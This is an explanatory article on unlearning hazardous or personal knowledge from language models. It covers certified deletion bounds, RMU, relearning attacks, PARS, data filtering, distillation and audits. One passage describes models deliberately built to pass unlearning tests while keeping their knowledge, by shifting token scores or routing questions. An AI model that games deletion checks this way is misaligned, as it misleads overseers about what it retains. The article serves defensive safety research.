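Pr[U(A(D), D, F) is in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Ā(D without F) is in O] + δ

for every D, F and set O of possible models, and also satisfies the inequality with the two probabilities swapped. Retraining achieves ε = 0 and δ = 0. Larger values allow the two distributions to differ more.

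The condition holds for every set O, so it covers every attack, including probes and fine-tuning methods that nobody has invented yet. Koloskova and colleagues used ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 in their experiments. At those values, an attack that extracts an answer from the comparison model 10% of the time can succeed on the unlearned model at most e · 10% + 0.001% ≈ 27% of the time. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) stresses that "certified" refers to this closeness, not to passing a particular audit.

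However, the certificate covers records, not the facts in them. Even if a developer deletes an encyclopedia article about the Suez Canal with a perfect certificate, the model can still learn from thousands of other texts that the canal opened in 1869. *Position* (2026) proposes reserving the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, which it says is not equivalent to changing a model's behaviour.

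### What a proof would have to bound

A proof has to limit how far F could have moved any of the weights. Koloskova and colleagues do this with clipping and noise. Their simplest baseline shortens the whole vector of weights to a maximum length C₀, so that two models, one trained with F and one without, can be at most 2C₀ apart. It then adds Gaussian noise to every weight, with standard deviation

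σ = C₀ · √(8 · ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise has a standard deviation of 9.7 · C₀ per weight. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. It is about 1,400 times as long as the longest permitted weight vector in a network of 20,000 weights, and would be about 820,000 times as long in a model with 7.2 billion.

Koloskova and colleagues' own methods add smaller amounts of noise over many training steps on the retained data, clipping either the gradients or the weights each time. Ordinary training on the retained data then restores the model's accuracy. On an image task with a network of 20,000 weights, the gradient-clipping method reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes through the data, while retraining took 18. The advantage was smaller at 50% accuracy, which took 23 passes rather than 30. The researchers acknowledge that very large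 models are harder to handle, because the noise problem grows with the number of parameters. Yang and Yeung say that exact and certified guarantees "do not transfer to full-parameter language models", although a developer who planned for it can delete data exactly by replaying a logged training run.

RMU adds no noise and leaves the 24 layers after layer 7 as they were, which rules out a useful certificate. To see why, suppose the developer fixes every random choice in the original training, and let O be all models whose later layers have exactly the values that training gave them. The scrambled model is in O with probability 1. If F influenced those layers at all, a procedure that never sees F cannot reliably reproduce their values, so its probability of landing in O is practically zero. The condition becomes

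1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ

which requires δ = 1 and guarantees nothing. Random choices in the original training could blur the influence of F, but the protection would then come from that training and not from RMU.

Layers that unlearning leaves unchanged don't weaken a deletion claim if they were never trained on the deleted data. Koloskova and colleagues certified deletion for a whole image model after applying unlearning to only its last three layers, because the other layers had been trained on public images and then kept frozen. A developer could do the same with a language model by using the private data to train only a small add-on.

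The certificate also requires a list of the training records to forget, which is a more basic problem for a developer scrambling a topic. RMU's forget set uses biology papers to represent a subject, and the model may have learned that subject from other texts.

### Why tests can refute deletion but not establish it

As with probes and repairs, one well-controlled success at recovering the information refutes a claim of deletion, but a failure shows only that the method tried didn't work. For any finite list of prompts, someone could build a model that answers those prompts as a never-trained model would and answers all others with its full knowledge.

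Yang and Yeung built such models to challenge their own tests. One kept all its knowledge but subtracted 10 from the scores of tokens in the answers it was supposed to have forgotten. In 12 of 45 cases, it passed every test that runs the model without training it. Brief retraining would have exposed this model, because it relearns the answers at once. Another sent questions that named a supposedly forgotten subject to a model that had never learned the facts, and everything else to the model that had. It passed their main screening test in 10 of 45 cases.

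A test can also use too few facts to reject any model. Yang and Yeung's screen ranks a model's losses on forgotten facts against its losses on facts it never learned. With four facts of each kind, the ranks can be divided between the two groups in 70 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. Because the screen compared up to 20 unlearned models at once, it needed a p-value below 0.0025 to reject one. It therefore could not reject any of the 820 models tested, however much they remembered. With 16 never-learned facts instead of four, the smallest possible p-value fell to 1/4,845, and the screen rejected 498 models. Of the 322 that passed, only 28% were statistically equivalent to a never-taught model within the variation between retraining runs.

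Retraining tests are more demanding but have the same logical limit, because a model can relearn slowly for reasons other than missing knowledge. A proof that retraining cannot restore an answer would have to cover every training text and learning rate, not only those tested. Proving that linear probes cannot recover an answer would be easier, because it requires only that the mean activation be the same for every answer. But this must hold for every question the claim covers, and a developer can measure the means only on a sample.

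### Training against probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a defence against their generative probes, called Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). It trains output heads on several middle or late layers to reproduce the forget texts as well as they can, and trains the model to make them fail:

total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss − β · average loss of the best probes

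The minus sign rewards the model when the probes do badly. The forget loss comes from NPO.

The researchers tested PARS on news articles by retraining each unlearned model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. The table gives the overlap between each model's continuation of an article and the true text. The original model's overlap was 56.3.

| Method | Before retraining | After retraining |
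|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 39.5 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 |

PARS ends 35% below SAM, a version of NPO designed to resist relearning. The paper's text gives this reduction as 61%, which does not match its scores. On questions about the news, the difference is about 10% (45.3 against 50.1), but the text gives it as 19%.

Even with PARS, nearly half of the original overlap came back. Some of that may be new learning, because the retraining used forget texts. On TOFU, PARS did no better than NPO after retraining, with both at 20.4. It also added about two hours of training on each benchmark. The evidence supports a claim that PARS increases resistance to one kind of retraining. The researchers did not try PARS on WMDP. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, a simpler change to RMU, limiting the pressure to the minor components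 of the activation, lowers WMDP accuracy after relearning.

### Filtering the data before training

A model can't store information it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this directly by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of hazardous biology vocabulary, which removed about 8% of the main training set. A gentler version used a classifier to keep some of the harmless documents, and took less than 1% of the training compute to run. Filtering did not reduce the models' general abilities.

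The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of related papers, more than ten times as much training as the post-training defences in the comparison withstood. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a relative of scrambling that makes activations on hazardous text perpendicular to the original ones.

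In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

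The newest results come from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which filtered out medical documents and then used some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step lowered the probability the model gave those documents. The table shows how much medical text each model of about 1 billion parameters needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Medical tokens needed |
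|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

RMU added little to filtering, while suppression during training made relearning take 20 times as much training. The suppressed model relearns more slowly than the filtered model, even though it trained on medical documents that the filtered model did not. Resistance to retraining therefore doesn't measure how close a model is to never having trained on the data. And 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

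O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 300 million tokens of retraining, while Glarou and Jaggi's gave way after 0.1 million. Possible reasons include the different models, filters and tests of recovery. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, which can improve as the model picks up vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specific facts. A claim about "a stated amount of retraining" therefore also needs to specify what counts as recovery.

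Filtering cannot remove knowledge from a model that is already trained, and it does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a paper's abstract with the question, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking blocked this, so the two methods work better together. No combination withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the abstract.

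### Distilling the unlearned model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it to avoid passing on knowledge that remained hidden in the teacher after unlearning. Because that knowledge does not appear in the teacher's outputs, a student that starts from random weights has little chance to learn it.

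Their first experiment shows why the fresh weights matter. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only, then trained both the bilingual model and a randomly initialized network to copy the English-only model. Both matched its outputs almost perfectly. When the researchers then trained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, while the one that started from random weights learned at about the same speed as the English-only model. Matching the outputs of a model that was never trained on Korean is therefore not evidence of matching its weights.

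Distilling models after RMU also slowed relearning, though less convincingly in an arithmetic experiment. The teacher in that experiment was a poor RMU model that kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems it should have forgotten.

Because training a fresh student costs nearly as much as the original training, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model partway:

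new weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random weights

With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the student starts from scratch. The student then learns to copy the unlearned model until it recovers the useful abilities. At the strongest settings, this method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much compute. The developer needed to label only 0.01% of the training data.

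Those results come from small models trained for the purpose. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B with α = 0.25 and β = 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise. Relearning slowed after both RMU and another method, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and MMLU performance. They suspect that the model was repaired too little, since they distilled on text amounting to 0.015% of the original training data. Distillation doesn't certify deletion either, because the student learns from a teacher that depends on the forgotten data, and any trace in the teacher's outputs can pass to the student.

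### Who has access to the model

Hiding can be enough if people reach the model only through an interface that the developer controls, because they can send prompts but cannot delete a direction from the activations or retrain the weights. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) goes further and argues that guarantees should cover the deployed model's outputs instead of its closeness to a retrained model. This standard suits hazardous knowledge, because even a retrained model would be unsafe if it still gave a dangerous answer.

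This protection depends on the developer keeping the weights private and not selling fine-tuning as a service. Customers who fine-tuned a scrambled model on their own arithmetic problems might unintentionally restore the hazardous knowledge. The developer would need to reapply RMU after each customer's training, or test the fine-tuned model before serving it.

Once a developer releases the weights, anyone can run the repairs that worked on RMU, and nobody can recall the copies. So scrambling alone is not a sufficient safeguard for hazardous knowledge. Filtering the training data has the best evidence at a realistic model size, and a developer can add circuit breaking to a filtered model.

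Legal duties to erase personal data concern what the developer holds as well as what users can extract. According to Koloskova and colleagues, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to delete a user's data on request. The regulation sets no ε and no recovery rate, so we cannot tell from the tests here whether a regulator would accept suppression. But a developer who used RMU and then told someone their data was gone from the weights would be claiming more than the evidence allows.

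A person may also want proof. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose an audit that compares the original model with the unlearned one. For each answer, it computes

G = average over tokens of (log-probability in the original model − log-probability in the unlearned model)

If G is large for the person's data and near zero for everyone else's, the provider can show that it treated that data differently. RMU passed this audit on TOFU, but outsiders could also distinguish the model's answers about forgotten authors from its ordinary answers. That difference is itself a privacy leak, because it suggests that the model once held the person's data and that someone asked for its removal.

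The proposed remedy gives users fluent answers without the forgotten content, but it doesn't delete that content. The provider uses the original model, which still contains the content, to draft each answer, and the system rejects drafts for which G is too high. One of the training steps increases G directly, so a high value shows that the provider changed the model's probabilities, but not that the data is gone from the weights.

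It is safer to keep personal data out of training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam's developer scrubbed sensitive personal information from all the model's pretraining data. But automated filters miss some records, and a request to delete one of those would still require retraining, replay or an admission that the model only withholds the data.
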